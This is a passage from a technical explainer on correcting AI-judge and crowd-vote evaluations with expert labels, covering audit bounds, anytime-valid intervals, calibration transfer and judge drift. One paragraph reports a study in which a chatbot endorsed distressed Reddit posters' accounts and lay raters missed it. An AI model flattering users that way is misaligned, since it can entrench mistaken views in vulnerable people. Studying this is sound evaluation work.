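Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, pulls the weight towards a value that depends on the data. This September 2026 paper introduces evalstats, a Python package for small evaluations. The package redraws the labelled items 800 times and re-estimates λ each time. It then computes τ, the share of redraws in which λ is at least one half, and uses the weight

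w·λ + (1 − w)·τ, where w = n/(n + 20)

If the judge consistently looks useful across the redraws, τ is near 1, and if it consistently looks useless, τ is near 0. Arawjo also tried pulling every weight towards a fixed value. Pulling towards 0 lost the benefit of good judges, and pulling towards 1 gave worse results with poor judges than using human labels alone. The package also adds the uncertainty in λ to the variance, which widens the interval.

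### The evalstats simulations and the minimum of 30 labels

Arawjo tested nine common significance tests, each corrected with this method, in about 3.7 million simulated studies where the groups did not really differ. The simulated judges were noisy and biased towards one group or both. They scored every item, while as few as 15 items had human labels. When the items for human labelling were chosen at random, the corrected tests reported a false difference about 5% of the time, as they should. Tests on raw judge scores often did far worse, even when agreement was high. On five-point scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement.

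A test on real essays gave the same result. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Human raters' average scores were nearly equal across the topics. The judges' averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human raters, but a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Arawjo then drew 30 human-scored essays per topic, 300 times. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of the draws.

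The number of labels saved depended on ρ², as the large-sample formula predicts. At a ρ² of 0.4, the corrected tests were as powerful as tests on 1.57 times as many human labels, on average, and at 0.6 the factor was about 2.3. At 0.2, the factor was only 1.06 in the worst setting. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. That advice suits studies with a few dozen labels, where using a judge with a ρ² of 0.2 is like adding about seven labels to 30. In an audit with hundreds of labels at $5 each, the same judge would still cut the bill by 16%.

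The package reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition. That advice is based partly on the formula for w, which gives the estimated λ and the fallback τ equal weight at 20 labels and gives the estimated λ 60% of the weight at 30. The constant 20 in that formula is a design choice, so 30 is a rule of thumb for keeping the method stable. The estimate is still imprecise with 30 expert labels, and its margin is about ±14 points with a 60% pass rate and the running example's judge.

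### Intervals near 0% and 100%

The Wald interval, the textbook interval for a pass or failure rate, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable in small samples even without a judge. If experts find no failures in 30 answers, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval instead contains every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. For no failures in 30, it runs from 0% to 11%.

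Arawjo compared these intervals across simulated pass rates, some of them extreme:

| Labels | Coverage, Wald | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

The bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval because redrawing from 30 passes can only produce more passes.

### What an audit with no failures establishes

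Suppose experts read n randomly chosen answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 10% with 30 answers and 1% with 300. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure.

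A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 470 answers to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% can also miss the target by bad luck, because a sample of 300 will contain no failures only 22% of the time.

A judge does little to reduce these numbers. Suppose it flags 5% of replies and experts read every flagged one. To show that failures among the other 95% make up less than 1% of all replies, experts still have to check about 285 unflagged replies and find no failures.

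The same bound applies to a judge's errors. If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 labelled items, PPI estimates the judge's error as zero, and the interval reflects only the number of judged items. But the judge could be wrong on up to 10% of items. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the margin grows to about ±9 points.

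### When a few missed failures decide the estimate

When failures are rare, false alarms can also make a correction less precise. Suppose 1% of replies are failures and a judge flags 80% of them, along with 2% of the acceptable replies. This judge is right 97.8% of the time. But by the variance formula from Chen and colleagues, plain PPI with this judge would need more than twice as many expert labels as an audit without the judge, because the judge's errors outnumber the failures. The best weight on the judge is about 0.29, which would require 22% fewer labels than an audit without it. However, a random sample of 200 replies would contain only about two failures to use in estimating that weight.

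Sampling flagged items more heavily helps (see the section on choosing items), but it leaves each sampled unflagged item with a large weight. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 replies, and experts read all 100 and find 60 failures. The 9,900 unflagged replies contain another 40 failures, so the true failure rate is 1%. If the experts read 200 of the unflagged replies, each one represents 49.5 unflagged replies.

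| Missed failures in the sample | Chance | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 2.1% or more |

The estimate is right on average, but a single reply moves it by half a percentage point, almost as much as all 60 flagged failures do. The most likely result, a sample with no missed failures, is also the most misleading, because the estimated variance is then zero and the usual formula reports 0.6% with no margin of error. An exact bound on the failure rate among unflagged replies avoids this. If a sample of 200 contains no failures, up to 1.5% of all unflagged replies could still be failures, so the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%.

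### Stopping when the interval looks good

Expert labels often arrive in batches, and an auditor may recompute the interval after each batch and stop once it excludes some threshold. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance, and each further look adds to that chance. Suppose the true pass rate is exactly 60% and the auditor stops as soon as the interval excludes 60%. The chance of wrongly excluding it is about 14% with five equally spaced looks and about 25% with 20. An auditor who kept looking forever would eventually exclude the true rate.

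Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is also risky if failures are rare. The Wald interval is narrowest when the sample happens to contain few failures, so audits that stop early tend to underestimate the failure rate.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each item, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value.

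Suppose the auditor wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each expert label, stakes half of the current money on "no failure", at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. Each reply without a failure multiplies the money by about 1.005, and each failure halves it. If the true rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money ever reaches $20, the auditor can therefore reject those rates. Reaching $20 takes 595 replies if none is a failure, and each failure adds about 138. The fixed plan needs only about 300 replies, but the auditor can't continue it after a failure.

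### Anytime-valid auditing with AI judges

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine such bets with judge labels and unequal sampling. Their method, AAELI, dates from November 2026 and handles items one at a time:

1. One or more AI judges score the new item.
2. A model fitted to earlier expert labels predicts this item's label and how uncertain that prediction is. Until 30 expert labels are available, the method skips this step and gives every item the same chance of going to an expert.
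3. The method sets the item's inclusion probability in proportion to the predicted uncertainty, scaled to keep the average near the chosen audit rate. No probability falls below a fixed minimum, usually 5%, so no expert label represents more than 20 items.
4. A random draw decides whether an expert labels the item.
5. The method computes a corrected value for the item, built like a DSL pseudo-outcome. It learns how much weight to give the prediction from earlier items only.
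6. For each of 401 candidate averages between 0 and 1, a gambler bets that the true average is different, and the corrected value settles the bet.
7. The method drops every candidate against which the gambler's money has reached $20. The auditor stops when the remaining range is narrow enough.

Each prediction, weight and stake depends only on earlier items, so the method can keep learning from the expert labels without the bias that PPI++ gets from using the same labels twice.

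Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 items with three judges and repeated the experiment 500 times. With an audit rate of 20%, in more than 95% of the runs the intervals contained the true value at every point. They also tested audit rates of 5, 10 and 15%, or about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 expert labels. Coverage remained adequate, and AAELI needed the fewest labels of the five methods compared. Its relative savings were larger at the lower rates.

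They also computed ordinary intervals once, at the end of each run, which shows how much of the gain comes from better sampling and prediction:

| Audit rate | Coverage, AAELI | Width in points, AAELI | Width in points, PPI with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.6% | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 95.6% | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 94.8% | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The intervals remained valid even when the judges were poor. In separate simulations, Gao and colleagues made all three judges much too lenient, raised the correlation between their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and made them all fail on the same 8% of items. Coverage stayed above 95% each time, as expected for a design-based method, and AAELI still needed the fewest labels. Choosing items by how much the judges disagreed worked much worse than choosing them uniformly, whereas AAELI's learned rule saved about 10% of the labels.

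However, being able to stop at any time requires many more expert labels. The table shows how many it took to reach an interval 10 points wide (about ±5 points). The last column gives the number needed under the ordinary formula, using expert labels alone and a sample size fixed in advance.

| Quantity estimated | AAELI | Best other anytime-valid method | Fixed sample, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
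| Simulated average of 50% | 620 | 734 | 384 |
| Share of headlines that are misinformation (55%) | 616 | 742 | 380 |
| A judge's agreement with Chatbot Arena votes (62%) | 870 | 1,100 | 362 |

An auditor who can commit to a sample size in advance would need far fewer labels, even without a judge. AAELI makes more sense when the auditor will be checking the results as labels come in, or may have to stop at an unpredictable time.

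The method is also unproven for rare failures, because every average that Gao and colleagues estimated was between 50% and 62%. With a failure rate near 1%, a single missed failure could still count as 20. The gambler would have to keep each bet small enough to survive that, so the interval would narrow more slowly.

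## Comparing AI systems and reusing old expert labels

Most of the corrections described so far assume that the expert-labelled answers are a random sample of the collection being audited. But an auditor with 200 expert labels for last quarter's chatbot will want to reuse them for this quarter's, or for a competitor's. Whether that works depends on what has changed since the experts labelled the old answers.

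### What has to stay the same

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the old and new answers. PPI requires the judge's mean error to be the same on both sets, and regression calibration requires the same mean expert label at each judge score. If a chatbot improves while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge has fewer bad answers to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake, so its mean error changes. The mean expert label at each verdict also changes, as explained in the section on regression calibration, so only the Rogan–Gladen condition still holds.

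Lee and colleagues simulated this case with the judge from the running example. Half of the new answers were good, so the correct estimate is 50%. The share of good answers in the old, expert-labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The table shows the expected estimates at these two extremes, calculated from the formulas.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate if 25% of old answers were good | Estimate if 75% were good |
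|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | (uses no expert labels) | 60% | 60% |
| Old expert labels alone | Pass rate | 25% | 75% |
| PPI | Judge's mean error | 40% | 60% |
| Regression calibration | Mean expert label at each judge score | 32% | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 50% |

Tenenbein's estimate and PPI++ behave like regression calibration here.

This robustness comes with lower precision. In the earlier test by Landesberg and Narayan, when the win rate had not changed, the typical error was 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen and 0.009 for regression calibration.

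The judge's error rates can also change even if the judge stays the same. Lee and colleagues say differences in length, style and type of prompt could cause this. Suppose a judge catches 90% of short bad answers but only 50% of long ones. If half of the old system's bad answers were long, the judge's specificity was 0.70. If four fifths of the new system's bad answers are long, it falls to 0.58. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a true pass rate of 60%, the judge passes 70.8% of the new answers, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 68%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results, which would remove the bias in this example.

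PPI needs similar care when the mix of items changes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that unlabelled items improve an estimate only if the quantity being estimated depends on the mix of items. So whenever PPI could help, a change in the mix also changes that quantity, and the auditor has to decide whether to estimate it for the old items, the new ones or both combined.

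### Why shared calibration magnifies a mismatch

Suppose the auditor has expert labels only for an old system, B, and uses the judge's error rates on B's answers to correct the pass rate of a new system, A. Write Δq1 for A's sensitivity minus B's, and Δq0 for the same difference in specificity. If the true pass rate of A is θ, the judge passes θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0 more of A's answers than B's error rates would predict. Rogan–Gladen treats that excess as real quality and divides it by J along with everything else:

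bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

where J is the value for system B. If A's pass rate is 60% and the judge's specificity is five points lower on A's answers, the estimate is 3.3 points too high when J is 0.60 and 10 points too high when J is 0.20.

Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the division by J. With B's labels, its estimate for A is

θ̂ = (expert mean for B) + λ × (judge's pass rate for A − judge's pass rate for B)

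If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the difference in brackets is J times the true difference, so only λ = 1/J recovers the true difference in full. With that weight, the formula becomes Rogan–Gladen, as an earlier section showed. Fiedler proves this equivalence and concludes that any method that shares calibration between systems must divide by J. The usual λ, which minimises variance, would recover only a fraction ρ² of the difference, the same shrinkage that the pooled calibration produced. If A has its own expert labels, PPI++ can give a poor judge almost no weight and use those labels instead.

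### Fiedler's comparison on exam questions

Fiedler tested these methods on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two models of similar ability, using questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and assessed whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key replaced expert labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared design, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers, treating Gemma as a new model with no labels.

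The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Labels used | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge rates | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Twice as many | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
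| PPI++, separate | Same number, split between models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, separate | Twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw rates therefore put Gemma, the better model, 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The bias formula predicts an error of about −46 points from the calibration data, and the actual error was −38. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for Gemma removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because J for Gemma was only 0.09.

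PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval missed the true value of 4.8 points. An unlucky split of the questions is a likelier explanation than Fiedler's, which is that even PPI++ has coverage problems when the judge is very poor. PPI++ gave the judge almost no weight when estimating Gemma's accuracy, so the estimate was close to Gemma's accuracy on the calibration questions. The published error rates and estimates imply that Gemma led by about 12 points on those questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. Fiedler used only one split, so this single miss is little evidence of how often PPI++ intervals would miss over many splits. When Gemma 4 31B was the judge, the PPI++ estimate from the smaller set of labels was 13.7 points, and its interval just included the true lead.

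The judge was better at mathematics, with J at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and both PPI++ intervals contained the true difference. The shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead, although the two models were almost exactly tied.

A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true rates were 33% and 31%. Both rates were too high by about 39 points, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

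### The difference in J as a warning sign

Fiedler proposes checking ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two systems, before sharing a calibration between them. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 and its interval, −0.46 to −0.13, excluded zero, which was a clear sign against sharing. In mathematics, ΔJ was −0.12 and its interval included zero, yet the shared estimate was still wrong. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing.

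ΔJ can also be zero when a judge treats two systems differently. J adds sensitivity and specificity, so equal and opposite changes in them cancel out, but their effects add together in the bias formula. Suppose a judge is more lenient towards system A, with sensitivity five points higher and specificity five points lower than for B. ΔJ is zero, but with J at 0.60 the shared estimate for A is 8.3 points too high. A judge that favours its own model family could easily behave this way.

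Fiedler's engineering results are an example. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma, with an interval that excluded zero, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately and put the differences into the bias formula.

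### Paired questions and the cost of separate labels

When two systems have answered the same questions, experts should read both answers to each question they are given. The variance of the estimated gap is

Var(θ̂A − θ̂B) = Var(θ̂A) + Var(θ̂B) − 2·Cov(θ̂A, θ̂B)

Both systems tend to fail on hard questions, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise. For the earlier systems A and B, separate calibrations with 100 expert labels each gave a margin of about ±11 points. The margin falls to about ±8.3 points if both systems answer the same 5,000 questions, experts label both answers to 100 of them, and the part of the expert labels that the judge doesn't predict has a correlation of 0.4 between the systems. The analysis has to keep the pairs together, as Fiedler's bootstrap does by resampling whole questions with both models' answers.

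Shared Rogan–Gladen, which divides the raw gap by J, gave a narrower margin in that comparison. The variance of its estimate is

Var(pA − pB)/J² + (pA − pB)²·[ q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1 ]/J⁴

where the first variance is that of the difference between the two raw pass rates. The second term contains all the uncertainty from the expert labels, and it almost disappears when the raw rates are close. If both systems in the example had a raw rate of 66%, the margin would be about ±3.1 points, however few expert labels the auditor had. But a five-point difference in specificity would shift the estimated gap by 3.3 points, more than the entire margin.

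In the planning table, estimating one system's pass rate to within ±5 points takes 231 expert labels with the example's judge. Calibrating separately for ten systems would therefore take 2,310 labels and cost $11,550 at $5 each, about $10,400 more than sharing one set. However, the auditor needs labels from a new system to check that sharing is safe. Confirming that the bias from sharing is less than five points in either direction would take about 590 labels from that system, even if the auditor knew the old error rates exactly. The auditor could instead use 231 labels from the new system to estimate its pass rate directly to within ±5 points.

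Fiedler suggests that teams first establish that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, then share calibration in later evaluations. This could be worthwhile for a long series of similar systems, such as small revisions of one model. A safer way to reuse old labels is to fit the prediction f on them, then correct it with a random sample of the new system's answers, labelled by experts. The corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the judge behaves quite differently on the new answers.

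### Reusing a calibration on another task

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a calibration fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen judges, most of them small, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The eight tasks, with 40 items each, ranged from arithmetic to summarisation and programming. The correctness labels came mainly from answer keys and automatic tests.

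They tried two standard ways of adjusting the probabilities. Temperature scaling fits one number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, while Platt scaling also fits a shift up or down. The table shows how often each adjustment increased the squared error of the probabilities from their eight main judges.

| Adjustment | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
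|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

A few labels from the target task worked better than a larger number from a different task, though the difference was small for temperature scaling. Sixteen labels are still far too few to estimate a pass rate, since on their own they give a margin of error of about ±24 points.

The difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to whether a calibration carried over from one to the other. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

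Another possible remedy is to weight the old labels so that their mix of questions matches the new collection's. If long questions are twice as common in the new collection, each label on a long question counts double. Afrin and Shihab confirmed that this works in simulations where the two collections overlap. On the real tasks, weighting made almost no difference. The two tasks' questions were so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, and no choice of weights could make them match.

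They also prove that no method can guarantee a good calibration without labels from the new task. Suppose all the new answers look the same and get the same judge score, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The old labels and the unlabelled new answers are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same figure in both and is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

### When the judge or its prompt changes

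A new judge is an easier case, because an expert's verdict on an answer doesn't depend on which judge read it. The auditor can run the new judge on the whole collection, including the 200 expert-labelled answers, and recalculate the correction. At $0.01 per judgment, running it on those 200 answers costs $2. This works with any of the corrections as long as the labelled answers still represent the collection and nobody tuned the new judge's prompt on their labels.

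It is a mistake to combine verdicts from two versions of the judge. Suppose an update lowers the judge's specificity in the running example from 0.70 to 0.60, which raises the raw pass rate from 66% to 70%. Subtracting the old mean error of 6 points gives 64%. Rerunning the updated judge on the labelled answers shows that the mean error is now 10 points, and subtracting that gives the correct 60%.

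Updating a judge model can change much more than its average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives results for the main pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral).

| Update | Change in mean score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Pairs with tied scores |
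|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each. Scores this uniform would add almost nothing to the expert labels. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the model didn't have this problem when scoring code reviews.

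Zhang and Yang say a team can convert old scores to the new scale if only the average score has changed, but has to score the items again if their order has changed. If the new judge barely distinguishes between items, they recommend not using it. They estimate that about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items are enough to tell which case applies. In their tests, converting scores was a poor substitute for rescoring. A single conversion curve corrected the mean but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

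Companies that access a judge over the internet may not know that it has changed. To detect changes, Li (2026) uses an anchor set in *Who Drifted*, a fixed collection of human-labelled answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. If the usual gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed, since the answers and labels have not. Li measures changes in this gap with the kind of betting method described in the previous section, so a team can check it continuously. A second monitor tracks scores on new answers. If both monitors raise an alarm within a set number of items of each other, Li attributes the change to the judge.

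Li tested the method on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method correctly identified a judge change in all 60 runs. When a stricter judging prompt made the product appear to get worse, the method attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 items, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test on the anchor scores after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

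An anchor set can't detect every problem, because its answers never change. *PromptOps* (2026) describes unchanged judges that lose agreement with people because users' behaviour, the application's policies or the kinds of cases have changed. If a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes than the old one, the judge may miss more of them while its scores on the anchors stay the same. Detecting this requires expert labels on the new answers. If the policy that defines a pass has changed, experts also have to reread the old answers before anyone can reuse the old labels.

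## Correcting crowd preference labels

Crowd workers and website visitors usually label model outputs by choosing the better of two answers. An auditor can correct their votes much like an AI judge's verdicts, but first has to decide what the votes should measure. If the auditor wants to know how often users prefer one model to another, the votes of a representative sample of users are the ground truth, and correcting them with an expert-labelled subsample would measure something different. If the auditor wants to know how accurate or safe the answers are, the votes are error-prone measurements.

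### User preference or expert judgement

The best argument for user preference is that assistants exist to serve the people who use them, and those people know what they wanted. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper presenting the voting site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Many requests, such as those for a poem or a travel plan, have no correct answer. An expert who disagrees with the user about a poem has different taste, and correcting the vote would only replace the tastes of many users with those of a few experts.

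The best argument for using experts is that users can't penalise faults they don't notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies from GPT-5.6 to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of events or moral judgement of others, which could entrench a mistaken view. The majority vote of about three lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. GPT-5.6 endorsed more when it played a friend than when it played a therapist, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). More helpfulness ratings would make the helpfulness estimates more precise but wouldn't measure endorsement.

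In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave several chatbots similarly favourable ratings for their medical answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

An auditor who uses user preference as the standard still has to specify which users. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between two chatbots. The more educated group preferred one called Verity 64% of the time, compared with 28% for the less educated group. Some participants found Verity too passive because they expected a prescription and didn't count rest as treatment.

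Some sites avoid the conflict by recruiting experts as users. On *MedArena* (2026), clinicians vote on answers to their own medical questions. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications, because its developers considered votes from the general public inadequate for questions about scientific literature. Other sites can report the raw win rate as a measure of user preference and a corrected win rate as a measure of expert judgement.

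### How far crowds and experts disagree

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked the site's own votes by having graduate students rejudge 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. These experts didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes per battle looking up facts.

| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against | Users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Experts' average minus users |
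|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% | +6.9 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% | +9.7 points |

Users agreed with individual experts on 73 to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users missing factual errors and conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They did not use the expert labels to correct the leaderboard.

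The agreement figures make users' votes look more informative about expert judgments than they are, because both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. Two raters who chose it independently in 81% and 89% of battles would agree on 75% of them by chance, and users agreed with Expert 1 on only 72.8% of the Llama battles. If every verdict counts as a win or a loss, the published figures imply a ρ² between about 0 and 0.23, depending on the expert and the opponent. A single user's vote would therefore save few expert labels.

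Crowd workers and experts also disagree in larger datasets. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used 10,461 comparisons between six models, and two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison. Replacing the crowd labels with expert labels reversed the verdict on 29.8% of the comparisons but left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out when win rates are calculated, and a set of only six models may have few pairs close enough to swap places. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

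Crowd workers can also disagree about what a reply does. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes one reply that different crowd workers labelled as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. In the conversations examined, experts never disagreed about whether a reply was dismissive or validating.

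These studies measure the error, but it is hard to find published work that uses a random expert subsample to correct crowd preferences between AI models. Most related papers treat human votes as the truth and use them to correct AI judges. The same methods apply if crowd votes replace the judge labels and expert labels replace the human votes. Because published examples are scarce, the ones below are illustrative.

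### A win rate with ties and order effects

Suppose users have cast 10,000 votes on models A and B. A vote for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for B as 0, which gives A an average of 58%. The auditor draws 200 of these battles at random and has an expert judge each one, with the answers in random order:

| | Expert prefers A | Expert calls a tie | Expert prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
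| User prefers A | 62 | 12 | 26 | 100 |
| User calls a tie | 8 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
| User prefers B | 14 | 8 | 46 | 68 |
| Total | 84 | 30 | 86 | 200 |

In this sample, users preferred A in 58% of comparisons and experts preferred it in (84 + 15)/200, or 49.5%. The mean expert-minus-crowd difference is therefore −8.5 points. Adding it to the 58% from all 10,000 votes gives a corrected estimate of 49.5%, so the models are about equal in the experts' view.

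Plain PPI gives a margin of error of ±6.9 points, compared with ±6.4 from the 200 expert labels alone, because it gives the crowd votes too much weight. The squared correlation between the votes and the expert labels (ρ²) is 0.17, so the best weight on the votes is 0.42, while plain PPI uses 1. With the best weight, the margin falls to ±5.8.

The order in which people see two answers also affects their votes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that paid annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so some of this gap may not be bias. Suppose users in the example favour the second answer by about that much, so that A averages 60% when it appears second and 55% when it appears first. If the site showed A second in 60% of battles, balancing the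 order would lower its average only from 58% to 57.5%.

The random subsample corrects for this because it contains the same mix of orders as the full collection. If the auditor had sampled only battles in which A appeared first, the mean difference would have been −5.5 points and the corrected rate 52.5%, three points too high. The experts also need to see the answers in a balanced order, or their own preference for second answers would bias the labels treated as correct.

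The win rate being estimated depends on how the auditor counts ties. If the auditor drops them, A wins 59.5% (100/168) of the users' decisive votes in the sample and 49.4% (84/170) of the experts'. Experts and users call different battles ties, so to correct this win rate, the auditor should estimate A's share of wins and its share of losses separately, then divide the share of wins by the sum of the two. Zheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time on decisive votes but only 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate verdict.

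### A corrected Bradley–Terry ranking

Leaderboards combine votes on many pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score βi and sets the chance that people prefer i to j at

σ(βi − βj)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. To fit it, the analyst chooses scores so that each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. Busy sites show some pairs more often than others, so *Chatbot Arena* divides each vote by P, the chance that the site would show that pair. Otherwise the pairs that the site favours would influence the ranking more. That matters because real preferences never follow the model exactly.

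The corrected version adds the expert residual to each vote. For every model i, the scores must satisfy

Σ (1/Pt)·[ Ŷt − σ(βi − βj) + (Rt/πt)(Yt − Ŷt) ] = 0

The sum is over the battles t that involve model i. Ŷt is the crowd's verdict from i's side, and Yt is the expert's. Rt and πt mean the same as in the design-based estimator, and the residual term removes the crowd's bias for the same reason as it does there.

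If every pair counts equally, this simplifies. Each model's predicted win rates against the others must add up to the sum of its corrected win rates. Suppose a third model, C, joins the example, and each pair has 10,000 votes and 200 expert labels:

| Pair | Crowd | Expert minus crowd | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 58.0% | −8.5 | 49.5% |
| A against C | 70.0% | −3.0 | 67.0% |
| B against C | 65.0% | +4.0 | 69.0% |

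For A, the condition is σ(βA − βB) + σ(βA − βC) = 0.495 + 0.670. With C's score fixed at zero, the crowd votes give A a score of 0.88 and B a score of 0.59. The corrected scores are 0.73 and 0.77, so B moves narrowly ahead. A's lead over B goes from 0.29 ± 0.03 to −0.04 ± 0.24, assuming the residuals vary as much for the other pairs as for A and B. The 600 expert labels show that the crowd's confident ranking is unreliable, but they are too few to determine which model is better.

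*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for sites that choose each pair of models based on earlier votes. The method uses human votes to correct an AI judge and gives the judge a separate weight for each pair. If crowd votes replaced the judge, they would get a weight near zero on any pair where they predict expert preferences badly. The standard errors remain valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, as long as every pair keeps some minimum chance of appearing.

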